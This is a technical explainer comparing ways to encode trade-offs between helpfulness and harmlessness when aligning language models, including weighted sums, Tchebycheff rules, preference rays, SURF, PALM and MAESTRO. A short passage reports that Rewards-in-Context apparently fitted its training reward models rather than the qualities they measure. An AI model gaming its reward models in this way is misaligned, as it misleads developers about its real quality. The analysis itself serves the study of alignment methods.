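1. For every preference, the trained model reaches the best possible value of the training objective.
2. The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

Panacea calls both assumptions easy to satisfy. The second is fairly plausible for mixtures like the one in the running example, because a model that can write both A and C only has to split its probability where the two texts diverge. The first is much stronger, because Panacea adjusts a small correction that all preferences share, and nothing guarantees that training finds the optimum for each of them. The theorem shows that a weighted sum doesn't by itself put any part of the front out of reach, but it doesn't show that training will reach every part.

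The proof also has a gap, although it can be repaired. Zhong and colleagues mix two policies, as above, and equate the mixture's score with the average of the two original scores. This is correct for rewards but not for the KL penalty. In the running example, with a uniform starting model and $\beta$ at 0.1, always returning A incurs a penalty of 0.11, so its penalized scores are (0.89, −0.11). Always returning C gives (−0.11, 0.89). These average to (0.39, 0.39), but the half-and-half mixture scores (0.46, 0.46) because it stays closer to the starting model and its penalty is only 0.04.

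The mixture scores better than the proof requires, so mixing still fills any dent and the conclusion holds. For DPO, mixing the two policies' probabilities doesn't guarantee a score at least as good as the average of their scores, but averaging their log-probabilities does.

### What Panacea's experiments show

Zhong and colleagues first trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Using RLHF with a weighted sum, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915 on the first-generation Llama, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of specialist models. On Llama 2, Panacea reached 840 and Rewarded Soups 519, though Panacea's solutions were less evenly spread.

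On the first-generation Llama, Panacea also beat a group of 11 models that Zhong and colleagues trained separately, one for each set of weights. Researchers commonly treat such a group as the upper limit, because each model learns only one trade-off. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what Panacea learns about one objective helps it with the other.

Later Panacea experiments trained Llama 3 on up to ten qualities, such as humor, formality and conciseness, by having it imitate example responses for each. With ten qualities and 715 test preferences, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for Rewarded Soups.

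Zhong and colleagues note that Panacea's fronts bulge outward, as the theory predicts. This is a weak test, because perfect training on weighted sums would produce a front without dents even if the true front had some. Training on the Tchebycheff objective is more informative because it can find points inside a dent. Zhong and colleagues compared weighted sums with the Tchebycheff objective using DPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. They scored each model by how often it correctly ranked labeled pairs of responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

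| Starting model | Method | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Sparsity (lower means more evenly spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Panacea, weighted sum | 0.322 | 0.30 |
| | Panacea, Tchebycheff | 0.317 | 0.95 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 0.319 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 | Panacea, weighted sum | 0.337 | 0.36 |
| | Panacea, Tchebycheff | 0.334 | 0.53 |
| | Rewarded Soups | 0.318 | 0.73 |

With both models, Tchebycheff training produced a slightly smaller hypervolume than training with weights, and its solutions were less evenly spread. If weights had missed a large part of the front, its hypervolume should have been larger. On Llama 1, its hypervolume was also slightly smaller than that of Rewarded Soups, although Zhong and colleagues say that both versions of Panacea found better fronts than Rewarded Soups did.

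The results fit the theory, but they come from one dataset, the differences in hypervolume are small, and a model that ranks pairs correctly may not write good responses. Zhong and colleagues report no Tchebycheff results for RLHF. They consider the method less suitable there because it requires knowing the best attainable reward on each objective, which is hard to determine.

### Where the objection survives

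The convexity argument assumes that the policy can mix responses, which a procedure that selects stored responses can't always do. In Directional Preference Alignment, for instance, the model writes 16 candidates for a prompt and learns from the one with the highest weighted score. If the candidates include A and C, the procedure never keeps B, and it can't keep a mixture of A and C instead. If they include B and C but not A, it keeps B whenever helpfulness has more than 0.6 of the weight. Whether the procedure can keep B therefore depends on which other responses the model wrote.

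A developer may also want the model to give the same answer every time. Grand-Clément points out that randomization can be hard to explain to practitioners in fields such as healthcare, because a random number generator makes part of the decision. A chatbot that decides at random whether to answer a dangerous question would be similarly hard to defend. Without randomization, the developer has to choose between A, B and C for that question, and weights can't select B.

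Over many prompts, however, a deterministic policy can achieve almost the same averages as a random one. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have responses with the same scores as A, B and C. A policy that always answers 500 in full and always refuses the other 500 averages (0.5, 0.5). If answers must be deterministic, the objection still applies to each individual prompt, but the requirement has little effect on the average over a large and varied set.

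The model may also be unable to represent the mixture. For example, a model might have a single control that produces A at one end, C at the other and B in the middle. This could happen if a developer averaged the parameters of a model that answers everything and one that refuses everything, and the averaged model gave hedged answers. No setting of the control returns A half the time and C half the time, so the front has a real dent, and maximizing a weighted sum always leads to one of the ends. This limitation is more plausible when training can change fewer parameters.

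### Valuing the average or each response

Even if a model can produce every mixture, a user may not want one. Suppose the user values a response at the lower of its two scores, because a helpful answer that causes harm and a safe answer that doesn't help are both worthless to them. B is then worth 0.4, while A and C are worth 0.

| Policy | Average reward vector | Value of the average | Average value of the responses |
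|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half A, half C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

The mixture is better if we first average the rewards and then value the result. If we value each response first, the mixture is worth nothing, because every response it produces is worth 0. With $u$ as the function that gives the value of a reward vector, the two standards are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[r]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(r)\big]$$

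Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call the first the scalarization of the expected return and the second the expectation of the scalarized return. They give an example in which an outcome is worth the product of its two returns. Ignoring discounting, one policy averages 1.5 on each objective and another averages 1. Judged by their averages, the policies are worth 2.25 and 1. But the policy with the higher averages gets nothing on one of the objectives in every run, so each of its outcomes is worth 0, and a person who values single outcomes should choose the other policy.

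*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) reports that Roijers and colleagues recommend valuing the average when a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate, and valuing each outcome when the policy will run only a few times or its returns don't accumulate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the second case with a medical treatment that trades a better chance of a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients.

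The average can be the wrong standard for a person who asks a chatbot one question, because that person gets only one answer. It may suit the developer better, since harmful answers add up across millions of conversations. But it can be wrong for the developer too, if one seriously harmful answer would do damage that no number of safe answers could make up for. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) likewise recommends valuing complete outcomes when the value function represents risk or fairness.

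Weights can't express this difference, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Both standards therefore give the same result when $u$ is linear. With equal weights, a user who receives A or C at random is as well off as one who receives a response scoring (0.5, 0.5) every time.

A user needs only a moderate preference for balance to favor B. Suppose the value of a response is a blend of its average score and its lower score, with a share $t$ on the lower score. B is worth 0.4 for any $t$, while A and C are each worth $0.5(1-t)$. B is therefore worth more when $t$ exceeds 0.2, and a user with such a $t$ should prefer the partial answer to the mixture.

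Ordinary RLHF can serve such a user if the developer changes the score. If the score is the lower of the two rewards, the starting model is uniform and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model returns B 96% of the time. If the score is a weighted sum of the two rewards, B's share never rises above its initial one-third, for any weights or $\beta$.

The developer can still use weights by adding the lower of the two scores as a third objective. Responses A, B and C then have rewards of (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0). With weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), A and C score 0.3 and B scores 0.4. Weights on the original two objectives could not favor B because neither objective measured balance within a response.

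Replacing weights with a rule that favors balance isn't enough, because it also matters whether the rule applies to single responses or to averages. The table shows the best choices at equal preference, without a KL penalty.

| Rule | Applied to each response | Applied to average rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A, C or any mixture of them | A, C or any mixture of them |
| Tchebycheff | B | Half A, half C |

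Qiu and colleagues apply the Tchebycheff rule to averages. Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues, does the same in its theorem, but its formula for RLHF applies the rule to each response before averaging. In the running example, with a uniform starting model and $\beta$ at 0.1, optimizing that formula would give a model that produces B 79% of the time.

ParetoHqD, the main method that uses preference rays, weakens its case against weights by combining the two standards. Gu and colleagues define their goal in terms of a policy's average rewards, but their evidence that weights miss concave regions comes from single responses, including an artificial dataset with a concave front. A concave region among single responses doesn't imply one among averages, because a sufficiently flexible model can mix the responses on either side of it. If the goal is instead for each response to be balanced, the objection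 holds, but average rewards can't show whether a method has succeeded, because a model that never gives a balanced answer can still average (0.5, 0.5).

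## Does the model deliver the trade-off it was asked for?

A model may be able to produce a trade-off that users can't request by setting weights. For example, it can reach any point on the straight front between the full answer (A) and the refusal (C) by mixing the two. Without a KL penalty, though, any weight above 0.5 on helpfulness yields A every time, and any weight below 0.5 yields C. At exactly 0.5, every mixture earns the same weighted score, so training could end at any of them. No choice of weights therefore guarantees a user an average of (0.9, 0.1), but a preference ray for (0.9, 0.1) meets the front at that point.

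The convexity theorems guarantee that each point on such a front is optimal for some choice of weights, but other points may tie with it, so optimizing with those weights may lead to one of them instead.

### Control as a separate requirement

Qiu and colleagues want a training objective to reach every Pareto optimal policy and to let the user's preference determine which one it reaches. An objective can meet one requirement without the other. The Pareto suboptimality gap, for example, measures how far a policy falls short of the front. It is zero for every weakly Pareto optimal policy, so minimizing it can lead to any of them. But the formula doesn't include the user's preference, so the user can't influence which policy training reaches.

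Weighted sums take a preference as input, but many policies can be optimal for the same weights. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The rewards of all mixtures of the two lie on a straight line and have the same weighted sum when the weights are equal. To recover these mixtures, a developer would have to find every solution to one weighted problem, which is computationally difficult.

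Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall, gives each of these mixtures its own preference. On the front between A and C, a point $(h, 1-h)$ has shortfalls of $1-h$ and $h$. The rule makes the weighted shortfalls equal:

$$w_1(1-h) = w_2 h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = w_1$$

A preference of (0.9, 0.1) therefore yields scores of (0.9, 0.1), the same point the ray gives. The scores match the preference values only because this front is straight and runs from 0 to 1. On other fronts, different preferences can still lead to different points, but a user can't tell the scores from the preference values alone.

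This argument is strongest for flat fronts without a KL penalty. The penalty removes the ties, but a small change in the weights can still move the result a long way.

### Smoothing the Tchebycheff rule

The Tchebycheff rule can also produce ties, because it counts only the largest weighted shortfall. At equal preference, it gives the partial answer (B), at (0.4, 0.4), the same score as a response at (0.4, 0.5), even though B is only weakly Pareto optimal when that response is available.

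The smooth version replaces the maximum with a formula that takes every shortfall into account. With $s_i$ as the shortfall on objective $i$ and $m$ objectives, it minimizes

$$\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i s_i}{\mu}\right)$$

The result is at least the largest weighted shortfall and exceeds it by at most $\mu \log m$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.369 for B and 0.347 for the better response, so the better response ranks above B.

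Qiu and colleagues prove that, for policies that can randomize, the smooth rule with positive preferences yields all Pareto optimal policies and no others. The same holds for deterministic policies if $\mu$ is small enough. In both cases, when $\mu$ is small enough, all solutions for a given preference have the same average rewards, so finding one is enough.

Smoothing makes the outcome match the request less exactly. On the front between A and C, the smooth rule gives

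$$h = w_1 + \mu \log\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. For a preference of (0.7, 0.3) and $\mu$ at 0.1, helpfulness is 0.78 instead of 0.7. For (0.9, 0.1), the formula gives more than 1, so the model always returns A, just as it would with plain weights. Lowering $\mu$ to 0.01 brings the result back to 0.92. A developer therefore needs a $\mu$ large enough to break ties in practice but small enough to preserve control.

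### Choosing weights that space the results evenly

Another option is to keep the weighted sum and correct the weights. According to *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, May 2026), equal changes in a weight move the result unequal distances along the front. Its method measures this unevenness and compensates for it.

Let $R(w)$ be the average reward vector of the best policy when the first objective has weight $w$. The speed is the distance $R$ moves per unit of weight, and adding it up gives the fraction of the front covered so far:

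$$v(w) = \left\lVert \frac{dR(w)}{dw} \right\rVert, \qquad \Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w v(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 v(p)\,dp}$$

To get $N+1$ evenly spaced solutions, we choose the weights at which $\Phi$ equals $0, 1/N, 2/N$ and so on up to 1.

In the running example, with a uniform starting model and $\beta$ at 0.1, a helpfulness weight of 0.5 produces a balanced average. Weights of 0 and 0.25 produce nearly identical results at one end, as do weights of 0.75 and 1 at the other. Evenly spaced averages require weights of about 0, 0.435, 0.5, 0.565 and 1.

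For a choice among fixed responses with a KL penalty, Jiang and colleagues derive the speed exactly. They include the penalty in each objective and get

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\;\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2)$$

The variance is taken over responses from the policy trained at $w$. As $w$ changes, the result changes quickly if the policy mixes responses with very different balances, such as A and C, and slowly if it nearly always returns the same response. A weaker penalty also makes the result change faster for the same mix of responses.

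For larger problems, nobody knows $\Phi$ in advance, so SURF estimates it during training:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights.
2. Train a solution for each weight for a limited number of steps, continuing from the previous round.
3. Measure the distances in reward space between neighboring solutions and add them up to estimate $\Phi$.
4. Blend this estimate with the previous one, use the result to choose new weights, and return to step 2.

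Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in $\Phi$, combined with the error from incomplete training, is multiplied by at most $1 - \alpha/4$ each round, where $\alpha$ is the share given to the new estimate and is at most 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the value they used for language models, the guaranteed rate halves the error in about nine rounds. The error stops shrinking at a level proportional to $1/N^2$, because a finite number of points can't trace a curve perfectly.

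The theorem covers two objectives and requires smooth, strongly convex problems, though the convexity may appear only after a change of variables. It also requires each round of training to come close enough to the best solution. Small decision problems with a KL penalty can meet the convexity condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training a language model will meet it.

The table compares SURF with evenly spaced weights under the same training budget. The gap ratio is the largest distance between neighboring solutions divided by the smallest, so 1 means perfectly even spacing.

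| Task | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Hypervolume, SURF ÷ even weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt: value and travel time | 17.2 | 1.5 | 2.11 |
| Fishing and gathering wood | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Mountain car: speed and effort | 75.0 | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts: quality and faithfulness | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.07 |

Solutions can be evenly spaced without being good. On the treasure hunt, Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of specialist models, had a gap ratio of only 1.04, but its solutions fell short of the Pareto front.

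Only the summarization test uses a language model, the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B. The gain in hypervolume is smaller than the standard deviation across batches, and the gap ratio for SURF varied widely. The clearest improvement is that the standard deviation of the gaps, divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. The objectives are also an easy case, because Lee and colleagues found so little conflict between summary quality and faithfulness that many preferences produced dominated results.

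SURF also lets a user request a position on the front, such as a quarter of the way from one end to the other. This is easier to interpret than an exchange rate because it refers to what the model can do. But the distances depend on the scales of the reward scores, so rescaling harmlessness would move the quarter point. On an exactly straight front without a penalty, correcting the weights wouldn't help, because no weights single out an interior point. Jiang and colleagues also tried SURF with Tchebycheff scalarization on two standard test fronts, where it improved the spacing.

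### Offering a small set of policies

A user may not know which weights to request. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness. The policy trained with weights (0.75, 0.25) may still not behave as that user intended. The paper's method, PALM, builds a small portfolio of policies that users or developers can compare directly.

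A portfolio meets its guarantee if, for every weight vector $w$, it contains a policy $\pi$ with

$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_w - \delta$$

Here $J_w$ is the weighted reward minus any penalty, and $\mathrm{opt}_w$ is its best possible value. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, every user would find a policy whose $J_w$ is at least 90% of the best possible value for their weights.

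PALM starts with a grid of weight vectors that is finer near zero, where a small absolute change can double an objective's weight. It then trains a policy for one grid point at a time, skipping any point that the existing policies already serve well enough. It identifies these points without training on them by using the fact that the best weighted score at a point between two solved weights can't exceed the average of their best scores, weighted by how close the point is to each. Finally, it removes redundant policies.

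In the running example without a penalty, the best score is 1 when all the weight is on either objective, so it could be as high as 1 at equal weights. A and C each score only 0.5 there, so PALM has to solve that case, and the best possible score turns out to be 0.5. At a helpfulness weight of 0.75, the upper limit is 0.75, halfway between the best scores at equal weights (0.5) and at full weight on helpfulness (1). A already scores 0.75, so PALM doesn't need to train a policy for that weight.

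The guarantee comes with a limit on the portfolio's size. For $d$ objectives and tolerances $\mu$ and $\alpha$, Kim and colleagues prove that

$$|P| \le d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}, \qquad \varepsilon \le 2\mu, \qquad \delta \le 3d\alpha R_{\max} + 2\mu f_{\max}$$

With two objectives, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the portfolio needs at most about 557 policies to give each user at least 80% of the best score, minus $(0.06\,R_{\max} + 0.2\,f_{\max})$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest total of absolute average rewards that any policy earns, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest penalty. The theorem assumes perfect training for each weight vector, and any training error adds to the tolerances.

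The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller. The table shows the largest one for each task.

| Task | Objectives | Points in the grid | Policies optimized | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

At the same final size, PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the best weighted scores than portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights. The methods used different amounts of training, however, because the simpler ones optimized only the policies they kept. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran PALM's search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid, which optimized a similar number of policies on average but generally gave worse results than PALM's. For HelpSteer, they built the portfolio using 4 of 19 reward dimensions, and its performance declined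 only moderately when they tested it on preferences over all 19.

The safety task shows that evenly spaced weights can produce a redundant model. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with weights of (0.5, 0.5) gave almost the same response as the model with (0, 1). PALM instead chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30), and the model with those weights gave a response that differed from those at both extremes.

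However, PALM doesn't guarantee that its portfolio will include balanced behavior. In the running example, A and C alone form a perfect portfolio, because one of them is optimal for every weight vector. A user who wants B, or a mixture of A and C, won't find that option in the portfolio, even though they lose nothing by PALM's measure.

### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

SURF and PALM choose which solutions to offer. A model that takes weights from its prompt has to respond to any weights, including ones it rarely saw in training. Since the best mix of training weights depends on the objectives, Lee and colleagues adjust the mix during training with their method, MAESTRO:

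$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\, w \cdot J(\pi_\theta, w)\,\big]$$

$J(\pi_\theta, w)$ is the average reward vector the model receives when its prompt contains $w$. Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weight vectors, with one parameter per objective. Small parameters produce mostly extreme weights, and large, equal parameters produce mostly balanced ones.

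In each round, the model first answers a small batch of prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. To score these answers, the method converts each reward into a smoothed rank within the batch, so that an objective with numerically larger rewards doesn't dominate. It then shifts the distribution toward the weights that earned low scores, draws new weights from it, and trains the model on them with ordinary reinforcement learning.

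Lee and colleagues train on a distribution of weight vectors rather than only the worst one, because the worst one can change abruptly. They limit the parameters to keep the training weights spread out.

In results reported in October 2026, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three objective pairs tested. On BeaverTails, its worst result across preferences was better than any rival method's worst. Training took 8.95 GPU hours for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 101.94 for training a separate model for each of 11 weight settings. The adversary's advantage over three fixed preference distributions was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness but substantial for humor and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions covered the difficult preferences.

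MAESTRO also learned more than the meaning of particular weights, because its training carried over to new objectives. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of objectives, then requested the other pair by changing only the text of the prompt. The model's responses covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's responses to the same prompts.

A low weighted score doesn't always mean a model serves a preference badly. In the running example, the best possible score is 1 for someone who cares about only one objective and 0.5 for someone with equal weights. The adversary would therefore favor equal weights even if the model were already perfect. Focusing training on the preference with the largest gap between the actual and best possible scores would avoid this, but a developer would have to know or estimate the best score for each preference. Because MAESTRO still maximizes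 a weighted sum, it also can't resolve the tie on a straight front, and although it can train a model to respond well to a weight of 0.9, that response may still be A every time.

### Asking for scores directly

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context replace weights with target scores. According to Lee and colleagues, both methods put reward values in the prompt and train the model on example responses. If a developer knows each example's scores, they can label it with them, and the model learns what kind of response goes with helpfulness at 0.9 and harmlessness at 0.6. This seems to be the most direct way to request a trade-off, since the request and the result are in the same units.

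The objection is that the requested scores may not be attainable. Suppose that the best trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on some prompt lie on a straight line from (0.9, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.9). If a user requests (0.9, 0.9), the model can't produce a response with those scores, and the training data can't contain one for that prompt. Training on labeled examples doesn't determine which score to lower, so the model might keep helpfulness at 0.9, keep harmlessness at 0.9, or score below 0.9 on both.

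Length creates the same problem if more helpful answers are also longer, because a user can ask for a very helpful, short answer without knowing that none exists. Lee and colleagues also note that these methods require knowing the range of each reward. Even knowing both ranges isn't enough, because a target of (0.9, 0.9) can be within range on each objective when no answer reaches both.

Rewards-in-Context converts preference values into target scores, so users don't have to choose the scores themselves. Gu and colleagues say that, with $M$ objectives, the rule gives any objective whose preference value is above $1/M$ the highest score in the dataset as its target. Only the targets for objectives with smaller preference values vary. They object that this rule can't capture the different trade-offs between objectives and doesn't produce well-distributed solutions. They support this with a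 schematic diagram, not measurements.

With two objectives, the model can still receive a different request for each preference, so the objection is too strong. For example, preferences of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) both set the helpfulness target to its maximum, but their harmlessness targets can differ. In the tests in *One Model for All*, Rewards-in-Context mostly followed the requested order with two objectives, though not perfectly.

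With three objectives, the rule loses information. Two users with preferences of (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) and (0.35, 0.45, 0.20) for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor disagree about which of the first two matters more. But both users get the maximum target for helpfulness and harmlessness, because all four of their values for those objectives are above one-third. Control in *One Model for All* was also much weaker with three objectives, which is consistent with this problem but doesn't prove that the rule caused it.

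The rule also routinely sets infeasible targets. For those two users, it combines the best helpfulness score in the dataset with the best harmlessness score. This avoids setting the target for an important objective below what the model could achieve, but the result then depends on how the model responds to score combinations that it rarely or never saw in training.

A model can meet a target score without delivering the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Lee and colleagues rescored the responses of several methods with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. MAESTRO remained ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. They take this as a sign that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the reward models it was trained with instead of harmlessness and helpfulness.

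### When a requested balance doesn't exist

A ray is easier to satisfy than a set of exact scores because it specifies only a balance between objectives. With two objectives and an unbroken front, every ratio of shortfalls occurs at some point on the front, provided that we measure the shortfalls from the true ideal point. The shortfall on helpfulness is zero at one end of the front and the shortfall on harmlessness is zero at the other, so the ratio passes through every value along the way.

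The guarantee fails if the ideal point is wrong. ParetoHqD sets it to the highest scores in the whole dataset, which may be well above what a model can achieve on difficult prompts. Suppose again that the best trade-offs run from (0.9, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.9), while the highest score in the dataset is 1 on each objective. A 90/10 preference requires shortfalls from (1, 1) in the ratio 1 to 9, but even the most helpful point on the front, (0.9, 0.6), has a ratio of only 1 to 4, so the preference ray misses the front.

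The table shows the result of this request under each encoding if the model can also produce any response worse than those on the front. It assumes perfect optimization and no KL penalty.

| How the 90/10 request enters | Result (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|
| Weight vector | (0.90, 0.60) |
| Tchebycheff, from the true ideal point (0.9, 0.9) | (0.87, 0.63) |
| Tchebycheff, from (1, 1) | Anything from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.90, 0.60) |
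| Ray from (1, 1), distance alone | A response on the ray, such as (0.90, 0.10) |
| Ray from (1, 1), after filtering out dominated responses | (0.90, 0.60) |
| Target scores of (0.9, 0.1) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| Position 90% of the way toward the helpful end | (0.87, 0.63) |

A response at (0.90, 0.10) has the requested balance, but nobody who asked for 90/10 would prefer it to one at (0.90, 0.60), which is equally helpful and scores 0.5 higher on harmlessness. ParetoHqD's filter and the weighted sum in Multi-Objective Control guard against such results. To do the same, the Tchebycheff rule needs either an accurate ideal point or the smooth formula, which breaks the tie in favor of (0.90, 0.60).

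A positive weight vector doesn't have this problem, because some available option is always best under those weights and no other option dominates it. But because there is always a best option, the user gets no warning when the balance they wanted isn't available. Every helpfulness weight above 0.5 gives (0.90, 0.60) here, so a user who raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.9 sees no change and can't tell whether the model is failing to respond to the weight or has reached its limit.

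With three or more objectives, the requested balance may be impossible to achieve even if the ideal point is correct. Suppose a user likes long answers, and helpfulness and length always receive the same score. A preference of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for helpfulness, length and harmlessness means that the length shortfall should be five times the helpfulness shortfall. No response can achieve this because the two shortfalls are always equal.

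When length duplicates helpfulness, a weighted sum and the Tchebycheff rule give different results. If helpfulness and harmlessness trade off along a straight line from 0 to 1, the weights on helpfulness and length add up to 0.6, so under the weighted sum the model maximizes both at the expense of harmlessness. The Tchebycheff rule uses only the larger of the weighted shortfalls for helpfulness and length, so the 0.1 weight on length has no effect. Under this rule, helpfulness and length each score 0.56 and harmlessness scores 0.44.

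If helpfulness and length are the only objectives, one response is best on both, and the Pareto front is a single point. So changing the preference can't change the balance, whichever encoding the developer uses. Jiang and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by requiring a real trade-off at every weight.

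## What do experiments comparing the two encodings show?

ParetoHqD, which trains models on examples near a preference ray, produced a better Pareto front than five rival methods while using less than half as much compute as any of them. Follow-up tests suggest that the ray did little to improve text quality. It may have helped the models cover more of the front, but those tests changed other parts of the method along with the encoding.

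### ParetoHqD and its rivals

Gu and colleagues started every method from Llama-2 7B and fine-tuned all the models with the same memory-saving settings. On the assistant task, the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, with humor as a third in one test. On the Reddit summarization task, the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post.

The finished models responded to 2,000 test prompts, with a limit of 128 tokens for assistant responses and 48 for summaries. Small, publicly available reward models scored the results. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness use GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

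The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness. These results are the same in the 2025 preprint and in the version that Gu and colleagues published in March 2026. A response is "collapsed" if it repeats itself or contains almost nothing.

| Method | Preferences tested | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 0.7526 | 7.03% | 55.87 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 0.6325 | 41.88% | 132.47 |
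| MODPO | 5 | 0.5074 | 13.99% | 514.19 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 0.3777 | 35.39% | 2,272.84 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 0.3605 | 31.29% | 923.68 |
| MOD | 11 | 0.3545 | 49.71% | 923.68 |

ParetoHqD's hypervolume was 19% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context and about twice that of MORLHF. It also did better in Gu and colleagues' plots for the Reddit task and for three objectives.

Using the ray contributes almost nothing to the low GPU time. Generating new responses for the second stage of training took 83.5% of the GPU time, and fine-tuning took 16.5%. The Pareto filter took 0.03%, or about a minute. A developer who chose the same number of examples by weighted score would have used nearly the same GPU time. MORLHF's separate training runs took about 455 GPU hours each.

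### What reduced the collapsed text

Gu and colleagues blame the collapsed responses on the conflicting patterns that, in their view, models learn from weighted sums.

The results in the table don't fit this explanation well. MODPO also uses weights, but its models collapsed less often than the original Llama-2 7B, which collapsed 18.63% of the time. Rewards-in-Context had the second-highest collapse rate, even though it trains on examples labeled with their separate scores rather than on a weighted total.

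A more direct test compares different ways of choosing the training data. It uses only the first stage of ParetoHqD.

| Training data | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama-2 7B) | 18.63% |
| Large set, ranked by weighted score | 35.74% |
| 100 examples with the highest weighted scores | 6.74% |
| 100 filtered examples nearest to the ray | 6.11% |

Cutting the large set to 100 examples lowered the collapse rate by 29 percentage points. Replacing the weighted score with the ray and its filter lowered it by another 0.6 points, or about 13 responses in every 2,000. The smaller set accounts for about 98% of these two reductions combined. The second stage of training then raised the rate to 7.03%, so the complete method produced slightly more collapsed text than training on the 100 examples chosen by weighted score.

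The 35.74% may not reflect the use of weights. Gu and colleagues describe the large set as the top $|\mathcal{D}|$ examples by weighted score, and elsewhere they use $\mathcal{D}$ for the whole dataset. If it means the same here, any ranking would have kept every example.

The measure is also rough. It counts a response as collapsed if it has fewer than five words or if any phrase of up to four words appears more than three times. Taken literally, the second condition includes single words, so an ordinary 100-word answer could easily count as collapsed for using "the" four times. The actual count was presumably narrower, or ParetoHqD's own rate would have been much higher.

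A very short response isn't always a failure either. In one of Gu and colleagues' sample conversations, the user's last message is two emojis, and several rival models replied with emojis. The rule counts these replies as collapsed. The earlier messages were about stealing credit card details, and ParetoHqD's model refused to help with that. Its response was arguably better, but because of its content, which the collapse rate doesn't measure.

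### Does the ray cover more of the front?

Gu and colleagues also compared how well the two small-set versions covered the front, first on the original HH-RLHF data, whose front is convex. For a preference of (0.3, 0.7), the examples near the ray lay close together, while those with the highest weighted scores were more scattered. As a result, different weights often selected the same examples, so the models trained on them behaved alike and left parts of the front uncovered.

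The overlap occurs because the method keeps 100 examples for each preference instead of only the best one. Weights' inability to reach concave regions can't explain it, because the front has no concave regions.

Suppose the best responses lie along a quarter circle and we keep every response that scores within 5% of the highest weighted score. At equal weights, we keep responses from 36° of the 90° arc. Changing the weights to (0.6, 0.4) moves this range by only 11°, so the two ranges overlap by about 70%. Selecting by distance from a ray gives a narrower range because responses to either side of the ray are farther from it, even if their weighted scores are almost as high.

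This is an advantage for the ray when a method learns by imitating many selected examples, but it doesn't apply to MORLHF, which trains the model to maximize the weighted score. Gu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the narrow fronts of all five rival methods to linear scalarization.

For the second comparison, Gu and colleagues built a subset of HH-RLHF whose front has a concave region, which the original data's front lacked. Selection by weighted score took no examples from that region for any preference. This confirms that the geometric problem can affect data selection, but it doesn't show how often real datasets have such a front.

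### The filter changed along with the encoding

The ray version also removes examples outside the best Pareto layers, while the weight version ranks examples by weighted score alone. The comparison therefore tests only two of the four combinations of encoding and filtering.

| | Without the Pareto filter | With the Pareto filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Weighted score** | Tested | Not tested |
| **Distance from the ray** | Not tested | Tested |

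The filter can widen coverage without a ray. In the running example, suppose the data contains the full answer (A), the partial answer (B) and the refusal (C), along with slightly worse versions of A and C that score (0.95, 0) and (0, 0.95). We select three training examples using equal weights. Without the filter, we take A, C and one of the worse versions, which scores 0.475 against B's 0.4. The filter removes both worse versions because A and C dominate them, so we take A, B and C, even though B lies in a concave region.

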